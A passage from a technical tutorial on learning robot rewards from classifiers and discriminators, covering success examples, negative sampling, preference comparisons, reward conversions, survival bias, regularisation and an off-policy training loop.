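where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the same log-probability from the next state, before the choice of an action. Either the event happens now, or it doesn't happen now but happens later. If the world involves chance, a policy derived directly from this equation counts on good luck, so Fu and colleagues also derive a version that holds the world's dynamics fixed.

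The choice between ALL, ANY and AT can change which behaviour is best. Suppose one policy hovers near the target and has a 0.5 chance of success at each of three steps. Another spends two steps winding up, with a 0.01 chance of success at each, and then has a 0.9 chance at the third. Under ALL, hovering is far better (0.125 against 0.00009). Under ANY, winding up is slightly better (0.902 against 0.875), and under AT, with the third step chosen, it is much better (0.9 against 0.5).

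Fu and colleagues first tested the queries with hand-written event probabilities that fell with distance from the goal. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to reach a target position. Its minimum distance to the goal was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL, but its average distances were nearly equal, at 1.35 and 1.33. The ALL minimum is higher than the ALL average, which is impossible if both describe the same runs on the same scale, so the size of the difference in minimum distance is doubtful. In a second task, an arm had to throw a block at a target. The minimum was again lower under ANY (0.25 against 0.36), but the difference was small compared with the variation between trials.

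The query also determines which examples the designer needs. ALL assumes that the event happened at every step of the recording, so it needs full demonstrations, while AT and ANY need only states from the moment it happened. This difference mattered little in practice: when the team learned the event probabilities from success states alone, the four-legged robot finished 0.64 from its goal under ALL and 0.62 under ANY.

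### Where the alternatives come from

The easiest alternatives to collect are the states a robot reaches by moving at random. Most of them lie near the starting position, so a classifier trained on them learns to tell the goal from the start. Its score for other states, such as those the robot reaches by walking a long way in the wrong direction, depends on how the network generalises.

A person can instead stage failures that look almost like success. In *PAKT*, a user operates the robot remotely and holds down a button while the task counts as done. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples (about 1,500 per task), and the rest become negatives (about 3,000). Users deliberately include near misses, such as a part pushed only halfway in or a memory module touching the wrong slot. According to *PAKT*, these reduce false positives once the frozen classifier is in use, though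 only for mistakes that somebody thought to stage. The section on robot arms covers hardware tests of such near misses.

Fu and colleagues compared the policy's own attempts, which need no staging, with those of a random policy on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze seen from above. In Ant, the four-legged robot has to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In Pusher, a seven-jointed arm pushes a cylinder to a target, using camera images. The table gives the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five runs. For reference, the last column gives the results of training on a true binary reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

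| Task | Success states | Negatives from a random policy | Negatives from the current policy | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With random negatives, the ant ended up on average almost as far from the goal as it had started, while with negatives from the current policy it covered most of the distance. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the negatives' source, because the discriminator trained on policy negatives also had the policy's action probabilities built into its formula, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and kept retraining while the other stayed frozen. Still, the results on Ant and Pusher are hard to explain if the source of the negatives made no difference.

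More surprisingly, the learned score beat the true reward on these two tasks. A binary reward gives a policy no signal until it happens to reach the goal region, whereas the learned score can rise as the robot gets closer. On Pusher, the learned score performed comparably to a hand-written reward that used the cylinder's exact position. A learned score can therefore be easier to learn from than the true reward, though it is no better as a definition of success. In Maze, the binary reward worked reliably and gave the best result of the three.

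Success states and fresh negatives aren't always enough. Eysenbach and colleagues tested earlier methods, including that of Fu and colleagues, on seven manipulation tasks. None made any progress on hammering or on picking an object out of a bin. Their own method solved both, but it also struggled with harder tasks that used camera images.

### When the policy starts to succeed

As the policy improves, more of its successes are labelled "alternative" in training. According to the Stanford slides, successful states still score at least 0.5 as long as each training batch holds equal numbers of examples and alternatives. The formula $p/(p+q)$ gives the same minimum, provided that every example is a success and the discriminator treats all successes alike. A success then scores 0.91 when the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 0.67 when it succeeds in half and 0.5 when it always succeeds.

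The reassurance fails if the discriminator can tell one success from another. Suppose the policy puts the mug on the left edge of the coaster in 60% of its attempts, while only 10% of the examples look like that. Those successes score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14. Real discriminators pick up such differences. Xu and Denil tracked an ordinary discriminator while a simulated arm learned to lift an object. As training continued, the discriminator still recognised the demonstrations in its training set, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell because it was memorising particular recordings instead of learning what lifting looks like.

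Bahdanau and colleagues deal with this by ranking the policy's states by the discriminator's current score, discarding the highest-scoring ones as probable successes and training on the rest as negatives. On the 990 block instructions, keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% gave a stable success rate of 99.5%. With larger fractions, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. The same learning algorithm trained on the true reward reached 99.9% with an auxiliary task and learned more slowly without it.

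This rule can discard convincing failures along with successes, since both score highly. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much may remove the most informative negatives. It could also remove samples that would have taught the discriminator to reject a trick, so the rule reduces the protection that fresh negatives are supposed to provide.

Xu and Denil instead change the penalty. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known positives and a mixture that nobody has sorted. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the policy's attempts succeed and these successes are distributed like the examples $p$. If $n$ is the distribution of failures, the policy's attempts follow $q = \eta p + (1-\eta)n$. The penalty for scoring failures too highly is then available without a single labelled failure:

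$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_n[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p[-\log(1-D)].$$

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes the same steps for recorded robot data. The full training loss adds $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_p[-\log D]$ for the positive examples. An estimate of the right-hand side can be negative even though the left-hand side can't, because a large network can memorise its positive examples. Xu and Denil therefore stop the estimate from falling below zero or a slightly negative value.

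Without that limit, the best possible score is $\eta p(x)/q(x)$, the probability that outcome $x$ is a success. If half the attempts succeed and $\eta$ is 0.5, a success scores 1, whereas the ordinary discriminator would give it 0.67. If the policy later succeeds every time while $\eta$ stays at 0.5, the score of a success drops to 0.5. Xu and Denil acknowledge that $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but they hold it fixed. When they tried different values on the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low and as a success when it was high.

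They compared the positive-unlabelled version with generative adversarial imitation learning on three simulated tasks, using 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking one cube on another. Every method learned to walk almost as well as the expert. On lifting, the original imitation method failed from the start. It worked once they randomly cropped the training images or changed their brightness, but the positive-unlabelled version still learned faster and came close to expert performance. On stacking, the positive-unlabelled version fell short of the expert but beat the imitation method with altered images by a wide margin.

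The same correction helps with a reward model fitted to a fixed set of annotated states. The discriminator learns which states resemble the annotated ones, and the policy receives the predicted reward only where the discriminator's score is above 0.5. On the lifting task, policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

Positive-unlabelled learning has a weakness similar to that of discarding. It pushes the discriminator to accept some share of the policy's attempts, but as Xu and Denil point out, how the classifier generalises determines which ones it accepts. The idea is still in use. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies it to recorded data for reaching goals, and *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies it to language models, whose sampled answers may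 include correct ones that differ from the reference.

If something can check whether each attempt worked, the designer doesn't have to guess. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a reward model entirely on the policy's own attempts, each labelled with its outcome. The training target for the last step is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The target for every earlier step is the model's own prediction one step later, so information about the outcome passes backwards through the attempt. They periodically retrain the model on new attempts.

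On real robots, this raised success rates by 20% to 26% over the initial policies. Under unfamiliar conditions, the updated reward model did 15% to 20% better than one that stayed fixed. The method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds and a reliable way to tell when it has, but no photographs of success. If there is no reliable way to tell, a person can judge a small selection of the attempts, as in the cloth-draping experiments.

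### Decoy goals

All the sources so far start from a task that somebody has in mind. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, train a policy to reach whatever image it receives as a goal, and no person supplies examples. The system keeps a buffer of images that the policy has already seen. For each attempt, it draws one image $g$ from the buffer as the goal and lets the policy act for a fixed number of steps. Then it draws $K$ other images $d_1,\dots,d_K$ from the buffer as decoys, and the discriminator has to pick out the real goal using only the final state. The probability it gives to the right answer is

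$$\frac{\exp(\beta\,\ell_g)}{\exp(\beta\,\ell_g)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\beta\,\ell_{d_k})},$$

where $\ell_x$ is the similarity between the final image and image $x$ in a learned set of features, and $\beta$ is a constant that they set to $K+1$. The policy's reward is $\ell_g$, or zero if $\ell_g$ is negative. It doesn't depend on which decoys the system happened to draw, which makes it less noisy than the probability itself.

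The decoys affect what counts as similar. In Seaquest, a video game in which the player steers a submarine, the policy can't control the fish, so their final positions don't show which goal it was pursuing and don't help the discriminator. The policy learned to match the submarine's position in the goal image and ignore the fish. It reached a large fraction of its goals in Seaquest and in a second game, Montezuma's Revenge. None of the comparison methods, including one that used pixel-by-pixel distance between images, reached goals reliably in either game.

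Results were more mixed on simulated physical tasks, where the method did better than other methods on several tasks but not all. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. The learned reward covers what the policy can easily control, so it may leave out what a person cares about.

Contrastive reinforcement learning, a later, related method, also uses goals as negatives. It pairs each state and action with a later state from the same attempt and contrasts this with states from other attempts. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that this does not use the goal the policy was originally pursuing. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) applied the approach in very deep networks. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has trouble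 with distant goals even at that scale, and proposes another classification-based method that maximises the time spent at the goal.

### Comparing the policy's attempts

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the behaviour and no photograph captures it, but people know it when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, show a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward $\hat r$ so that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

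$$\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is also a classifier, whose log-odds are the difference in total reward between two clips. Both clips come from the policy, so it doesn't need a set of positive examples, and its labels can't go out of date the way the label "alternative" does.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the robot trained on it did backflips too, but much less elegantly in the team's judgement.

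Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them. On simulated robots, rewards fitted to comparisons worked much better than rewards fitted to numerical scores, but neither was consistently better on video games. Clips were also more informative than single frames.

The person has to remain available during training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. According to the Stanford slides, comparisons also usually take more human time than examples. Photographs are therefore the better place to start if success is easy to photograph. Comparisons make more sense when the goal is the motion itself or when people can only judge which of two attempts is better.

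Recent reward models for robots generate many of their comparisons automatically. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They paired a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task, a video of a different task, or a successful clip with part of it played backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work. The model learned to prefer the successful attempt in each pair, and nobody had to label the pairs by hand. It distinguished successful attempts from poorer ones 32% better than earlier models.

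*RoboReward* (2026) creates negatives in a similar way. It replaces a video's instruction with one that the robot failed or nearly managed to carry out, or it cuts a successful video short. Failures made this way are plentiful, but they don't cover everything a policy will do. The wrong-drawer results in *CriticHack* used Robometer's score, and these wrong-object failures rose in all five runs.

The table matches common situations to a starting choice.

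| Situation | Positive examples | Alternatives | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manner of moving matters and someone can perform it | Full demonstrations or motion clips | The policy's own samples | The policy copies mistakes and habits |
| Only the end result matters and it shows in a picture | Success states | The policy's own samples, with positive-unlabelled learning or discarding once it starts to succeed | Successes scored as failures; convincing failures accepted |
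| The likely failures are few and known in advance | Success states | Hand-collected near misses, then a frozen classifier | Failures that nobody staged |
| One policy has to follow many instructions | Instruction and goal pairs | The policy's states under the same instruction, plus videos with swapped instructions | The number of pairs needed; wrong-object failures |
| Something can check the outcome of every attempt | The policy's successful attempts | Its failed attempts | A policy that never succeeds, or an unreliable check |
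| There is no task yet, only a wish for general control | Goal images from the policy's own experience | Decoy goals from the same buffer | Details that matter but are hard to control |
| People can recognise better behaviour but can't show it | None | Pairs of the policy's clips for a person to compare | Human time throughout training |

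## Turning the score into a reward and training the policy

A policy is trained to maximize the sum of its rewards over a whole attempt, so the formula that converts the score into a reward matters as much as the score. Even if the formula ranks every step correctly, a robot can still learn to fall over or walk in circles.

### Four conversions

Four formulas are common. Ho and Ermon's imitation method uses $-\log(1-D)$, the cloth-draping robot used $\log D$, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses the log-odds. The fourth comes from *AMP* (2021), a method for making simulated characters move like recorded motion clips. Its discriminator learns by least squares to output $d=1$ for the clips and $d=-1$ for the policy's motion, and the reward is

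$$\max\!\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14(d-1)^2\big].$$

The best least-squares output is $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which equals $2D^*-1$. Substituting this gives a reward of $1-(1-D)^2$, so all four formulas fit on one scale.

| Reward | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Clipped least squares | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

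Most of an untrained policy's steps score near $D=0$, where $-\log(1-D)$ and the least-squares reward are almost flat. Raising a step's score from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the first and 0.02 to the second, but it adds about 2.3 to $\log D$ or the log-odds. Near $D=1$, $\log D$ flattens out, while $-\log(1-D)$ and the log-odds grow without limit, so a single overconfident score can outweigh the rest of an attempt. The least-squares reward falls again when the discriminator's output exceeds 1, and reaches zero at an output of 3.

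Current work has not settled on one form of reward. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-odds on simulated robots, while *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, uses the clipped least-squares form.

### Rewards for merely surviving

Suppose $D$ is 0.5 at every step, so the discriminator provides no information, and ignore discounting. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the reward is 0.69 per step. A policy that finishes its task at step 20 receives a total of 13.9, while one that continues for 100 steps without finishing receives 69.3, so this formula favours never finishing. Under $\log D$, the reward is $-0.69$ per step. A robot that falls over at step 5, ending the attempt, receives a total of $-3.5$, while one that finishes the course at step 20 receives $-13.9$, so this formula favours failing quickly.

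Both problems arise because reinforcement-learning software normally counts everything after the end of an attempt as zero, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. The log-odds are zero at $D=0.5$, but they can cause the same problem. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's behaviour, so most of the log-odds are negative and ending the attempt early tends to increase the total reward.

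*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) shows that even a fully trained discriminator doesn't remove the bias. In its example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while another policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives the backward step a reward of zero because the expert never took it, but the policy collects the reward for the first step twice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

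They also trained a simulated one-legged hopper with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5. The policy scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A respectable score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. On simulated arm tasks that required speed, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

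Their remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the attempt. When an attempt ends, the software adds a step into an artificial absorbing state, which leads only back to itself. An extra input, set to 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, lets the discriminator recognise it. The demonstrations get the same treatment. The total reward from the last real step onwards is then

$$r_{\text{last}}+(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)\,r_{\text{abs}},$$

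where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for that step and $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state.

If experts finish quickly, the absorbing state is common in the demonstrations and scores well. If experts never fall, the absorbing state appears only in the policy's attempts and scores badly. In the example with $D$ at 0.5 and a limit of 100 steps, the policy that finishes at step 20 now also collects 0.69 for each of the other 80 steps, so both totals are 69.3. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the infinite sum directly, but training was much less stable.

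Giving every attempt the same length works too, because a constant added to each step's reward then changes every total equally. Chirra and colleagues run every attempt by their simulated robots for 1,000 steps.

Staying up is nearly always good for a walking robot, so designers often keep the bias and use a reward that is never negative. A fall ends the attempt and cuts off any further reward, which discourages falling. *AMP*'s reward lies between 0 and 1, and on most tasks an attempt ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses the same formula for a four-legged robot. *HumanMimic* (2023) takes the exponential of the discriminator's output, which is always positive. (The section on legged and humanoid robots discusses this choice for a sprinting humanoid.) The bias can still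 do harm. When *AMP*'s character had to copy a front flip, it tended to shuffle forwards instead, which kept it from falling.

### When the two classes are too easy to separate

If the policy's behaviour looks nothing like the examples, the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that when two sets don't overlap, some discriminator scores 1 on all the real data and 0 on all the generated data. In their image experiments, the discriminator's error fell quickly to zero even when the generated images were already very good, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training iterations.

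A perfect discriminator is useless for training an image generator because its score has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives the generator no direction in which to improve. A robot policy doesn't use that slope, but it has an equivalent problem because every attempt earns the same reward. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) describes this as a constant penalty for being far from the demonstrations.

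Suppose the discriminator gives a stumble a score of 0.0001 and a nearly natural step 0.0002. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, the better step earns only 0.0001 more, which is too small to stand out from the noise in training. With the log-odds, it earns 0.69 more, but that difference may well be meaningless. The discriminator's training penalty is already close to zero for both steps, so training does little to put them in the right order.

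A weak discriminator doesn't help either. The useful kind makes some mistakes and gives partial credit, and there are several ways to get one.

#### Limiting how steeply the score changes

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for steep changes in its output as the input varies. The standard version adds

$$\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}\,h(\hat x)\rVert-k\big)^2$$

to the training loss, where $h$ is the discriminator's raw output, $\hat x$ is a random blend of an example and a policy sample, and the target slope $k$ is 0 or 1. *AMP* uses a target of 0 and applies the penalty only at the examples. If the output still slopes there, some motion slightly beyond the examples scores higher, such as a stride a little longer than any in the recordings. The policy overshoots, the discriminator corrects for it, and training oscillates. When the *AMP* team removed components one at a time,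 the gradient penalty turned out to be the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the final motions had visible flaws.

Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. The outputs for two inputs can then differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Scores of 0.01 and 0.99 differ by 9.2 in log-odds, so two inputs with those scores have to be at least 9.2 apart. That distance depends on the units of the inputs, which is one reason rescaling a robot's observations can change the results so much.

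Mixup instead changes the training data. It blends an example and a policy sample in proportions $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and trains the discriminator to score the blend as $\varepsilon$, so the score has to change gradually between the two classes. With camera images, though, the blend is two overlaid images, unlike anything the camera would record.

#### Limiting what the discriminator can use

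*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) restricts the information that reaches the discriminator. An encoder turns each input into a random code, and the discriminator receives only the code. The training loss limits how much information the code contains about the input, as measured by a KL divergence. Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit forces the discriminator to make some mistakes. The limit also encourages it to use the most informative differences between the classes.

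The strength $\beta$ of the restriction adjusts itself during training:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\alpha(\mathrm{KL}-I_c)\big),$$

where $I_c$ is the limit, set to 0.5 in the motion experiments, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. This worked better than any fixed $\beta$ they tried.

They trained a simulated humanoid to copy single motion clips, with three runs per method. The table shows the average joint-angle error in radians. The last column is for a hand-written reward that compares the humanoid with the clip pose by pose.

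| Skill | No regularisation | Gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Both | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The choice of method made little difference for running, which was easy to learn, but a large difference for the acrobatic skills. The combination beat the hand-written reward on dancing. Only the policy trained with the bottleneck learned to run from a 64-by-64-pixel video demonstration.

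The bottleneck also helped rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning transfer to a new environment. Peng and colleagues learned a reward in one maze, then used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. With the bottleneck and a gradient penalty, the new policy scored 157, about the same as the expert's 153. Without the bottleneck, it scored about zero, with or without a gradient penalty.

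#### Measuring distance instead of overlap

Suppose every demonstration ends with the mug at exactly the same spot, while one policy always leaves it 10 cm away and another always leaves it 1 cm away. Neither policy's outcomes overlap with the demonstrations, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence has its maximum value for both. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, and here it is 10 for the first policy and 1 for the second. Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the form that a network can estimate,

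$$W(p,q)=\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f],$$

where $f$ may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A gradient penalty or spectral normalisation enforces this approximately.

The output $f$ is no longer a probability or a density ratio, and it has no upper or lower bound. In *HumanMimic*, the unbounded outputs drove the style reward almost to zero, and the policy failed to learn natural motion until the team added a soft limit on the outputs. The quality of the distance also depends on how it measures the distance between individual points. Durugkar and colleagues point out that two points on either side of a wall can be close in coordinates but far apart for a robot that has to walk around it.

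### How fast to train the discriminator, and on which negatives

Training the discriminator slowly is a simpler way to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that a discriminator without regularisation worked best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The rate mattered much less with a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation or mixup. They suspect that slow training has the same effect as those methods when nothing else restricts the network.

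However, updating the discriminator more slowly isn't always better. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains simulators with a Wasserstein discriminator, whose output approximates the Wasserstein distance only when the discriminator is close to its optimum. The paper therefore runs several discriminator updates before each simulator update. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for language models because an undertrained discriminator gives a noisy, exploitable reward.

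The discriminator also needs negatives from earlier in training. If it trains only on the policy's latest attempts, an exploit that the policy no longer uses disappears from the negatives, and its score can rise until the policy returns to it. *AMP* therefore stores past attempts in a replay buffer and draws the discriminator's negatives from there.

Suppose the discriminator confuses sliding on one knee with a rare motion that makes up 1% of the examples. When the policy stops sliding, its latest attempts contain no slides, so an optimal discriminator trained only on those attempts would give a slide a score of 1. If slides still make up 5% of the buffer, training on the buffer lowers that score to 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. But the buffer also slows the response to new tricks. If the policy has just started sliding in every attempt, but those attempts make up only 1% of the buffer, a slide still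 scores 0.5. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless found that the largest buffers worked best.

### Reusing old experience to train the policy

The original adversarial imitation method is on-policy, so it updates the policy only on fresh attempts and then discards them. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, it can take 25 million steps on standard simulated tasks. That is far too many for most real robots. Their off-policy version, which stores each step and learns from it many times, reduced the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average.

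Stored rewards go out of date because the discriminator keeps changing, so the method recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator each time it draws a step from the buffer.

The discriminator's negatives now come from a mixture of all past policies, whereas the theory calls for the current policy $\pi$. Importance weights would correct this by multiplying each stored step's contribution to the loss by

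$$\frac{p_\pi(s,a)}{p_{\text{buffer}}(s,a)},$$

which is how much more common the step is under the current policy than in the buffer. But both probabilities are hard to estimate, and a few huge weights can dominate an update. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that the method worked well, and this has become the usual practice.

Leaving them out means that a score of 0.5 no longer indicates a match between the policy and the expert. Suppose half the buffer consists of old failures that look nothing like the examples, and the other half matches the examples exactly. An expert-like step then scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and its log-odds are 0.69 instead of zero. The reward therefore still favours expert-like behaviour after the policy has matched the expert, which probably helps keep the policy there.

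The mismatch causes more trouble when the discriminator's formula includes the current policy's action probabilities, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Orsini and colleagues found that including these probabilities considerably reduced performance, mainly because doing so worked badly with an off-policy algorithm.

### What half a million training runs found

By 2021 there were dozens of variants of adversarial imitation learning, and most papers had changed several things at once. Orsini and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings and trained over 500,000 policies with randomly chosen values. They used ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations, covering five simulated walking or running bodies and a simulated five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. For each value of a setting, they report the performance someone could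 expect after trying about 13 random combinations of the other settings.

Some of the results confirmed common practice. Off-policy algorithms needed far fewer steps, and the absorbing state was crucial when attempts could vary in length. Without it, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas on tasks where longer attempts were better. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, so much of the formula's apparent success on those tasks had come from the survival bias.

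Other results were less expected. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but dropout and weight decay, both standard in ordinary classification, came close and did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest bodies, policies did very well without regularisation. This fits with *AMP*'s finding that the penalty was vital, because *AMP* tested acrobatics and regularisation mattered more on harder tasks. Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, and could help or hurt.

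The reward $-h e^{h}$, where $h$ is the log-odds, performed much worse than the others. Ghasemipour and colleagues had derived it to minimise the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. At a score of 0.95 this reward is about −60, and such extreme values probably explain its poor performance. Capping large rewards helped it considerably.

The warning that results depend on the source of the demonstrations has held up best. On most tasks the demonstrations came from another trained policy, as in most earlier work, but the door and hammer tasks also had human recordings. The log-odds reward worked best with machine-made demonstrations, while $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with human ones. Smaller discriminators, slower training and more regularisation also worked better with human demonstrations, and on the door task hiding the demonstrator's actions from the discriminator improved results.

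Orsini and colleagues suggest that the policy could not match the human demonstrations exactly, because people paused to think and stopped when they judged the task done, whereas the policy had to act for exactly 200 steps. When an exact match is impossible, the divergence corresponding to the log-odds reward can be infinite, while the one corresponding to $-\log(1-D)$ has a maximum. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two tasks. Even so, settings tuned on synthetic demonstrations may not suit human ones.

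The study also ranked settings by the simulator's true reward. An engineer who needs a discriminator usually doesn't have access to a true reward, so copying the recommended settings is easier than repeating the search.

### Searching for a better formula

People devised all these formulas, mostly from a chosen divergence. Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new ones as code. The search started from four known formulas. In each round, the model received pairs of formulas with their results and combined them into new candidates. The search then trained a policy with each candidate on the miniature Space Invaders game, measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the best candidates for the next round. It tested 200 candidates in three hours.

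The winner, with $x$ standing for the log-odds, was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1].$$

In terms of the score, this equals $D^3/(D^2+(1-D)^2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is 0.25 at $D=0.5$. It differs from $-\log(1-D)$ mainly in giving much less reward for poor behaviour. At log-odds of −2, the level of near-random play, $-\log(1-D)$ is still 18% of its value at $D=0.5$, while the new formula is less than 1% of its own. The new formula still rewards improvement between log-odds of −1 and 0, where many of the visited steps lie.

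On the game used for the search, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% compared with $-\log(1-D)$, the best of the four starting formulas. It also beat all four on two other miniature games. On simulated robots it had the highest average, but its median was slightly below that of the log-odds. A second search on the same game produced very similar functions, so the shape is probably not due to chance.

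The new formula's advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Across three games, it scored 0.80 with spectral normalisation, while $-\log(1-D)$ scored 0.32, where 1 is the expert's level. It also scored higher with a gradient penalty and with weight decay, but lower with no regularisation (0.80 against 0.85) and with an entropy bonus for the discriminator (0.61 against 0.73). All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the warning about human data applies here too. The formula is never negative, so it keeps the survival bias. With $D$ fixed at 0.5, loitering for 100 steps earns 25, while finishing at step 20 earns 5. It is a sensible second formula to try, with an absorbing state if attempts vary in length.

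### The loop and what to log

The following pseudocode combines the pieces into an off-policy version.

```
given: examples E, policy, discriminator D, empty buffer B
if attempts can end early:
    add absorbing states to the end of each example

repeat:
    run the policy for some attempts
    add absorbing states to them in the same way
    store them in B

    for each discriminator update:
        draw equally many steps from E and from B
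        loss = - mean of log D over the steps from E
               - mean of log(1 - D) over the steps from B
               + regularisation
        change D to reduce the loss

    for each policy update:
        draw steps from B
        compute their rewards with the current D
        change the policy to increase expected total reward

    every few rounds: save the policy and D, and log
```

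*AMP* uses an on-policy variant, which updates the policy on the newest attempts only and keeps the buffer for the discriminator.

The average reward is the obvious thing to plot, but it is hard to interpret because the discriminator changes too. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023), which trained a four-legged robot to copy animal movements, provides an example. Early in training the average discriminator reward fell rapidly while the robot's tracking of the reference joint angles improved quickly. Other quantities are more informative:

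- The discriminator's scores on its training examples, on examples held back from training and on the policy's latest attempts. If the held-back examples score well below the training ones, the discriminator is memorising.
- The discriminator's accuracy. If it stays near 100%, the reward probably carries little information, and the discriminator needs more regularisation or slower training.
- Reward per step and attempt length, on separate plots. A total that rises only because attempts are getting longer suggests survival bias.
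- The spread of the log-odds, since an average can hide a few extreme values that dominate the updates.
- The entropy of the policy's actions. Chirra and colleagues found that it stayed higher under $-\log(1-D)$ than under the true reward, which they attribute to a noisier signal.
- Some measure of the task that does not use the discriminator, even if it is only a person watching a few saved attempts.

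A policy trained with $D$ fixed at 0.5 is also a useful baseline. Training it requires no examples, and any score it reaches comes from the reward formula and the rules for ending an attempt, not from anything the discriminator learned.

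## Teaching robot arms from examples of success

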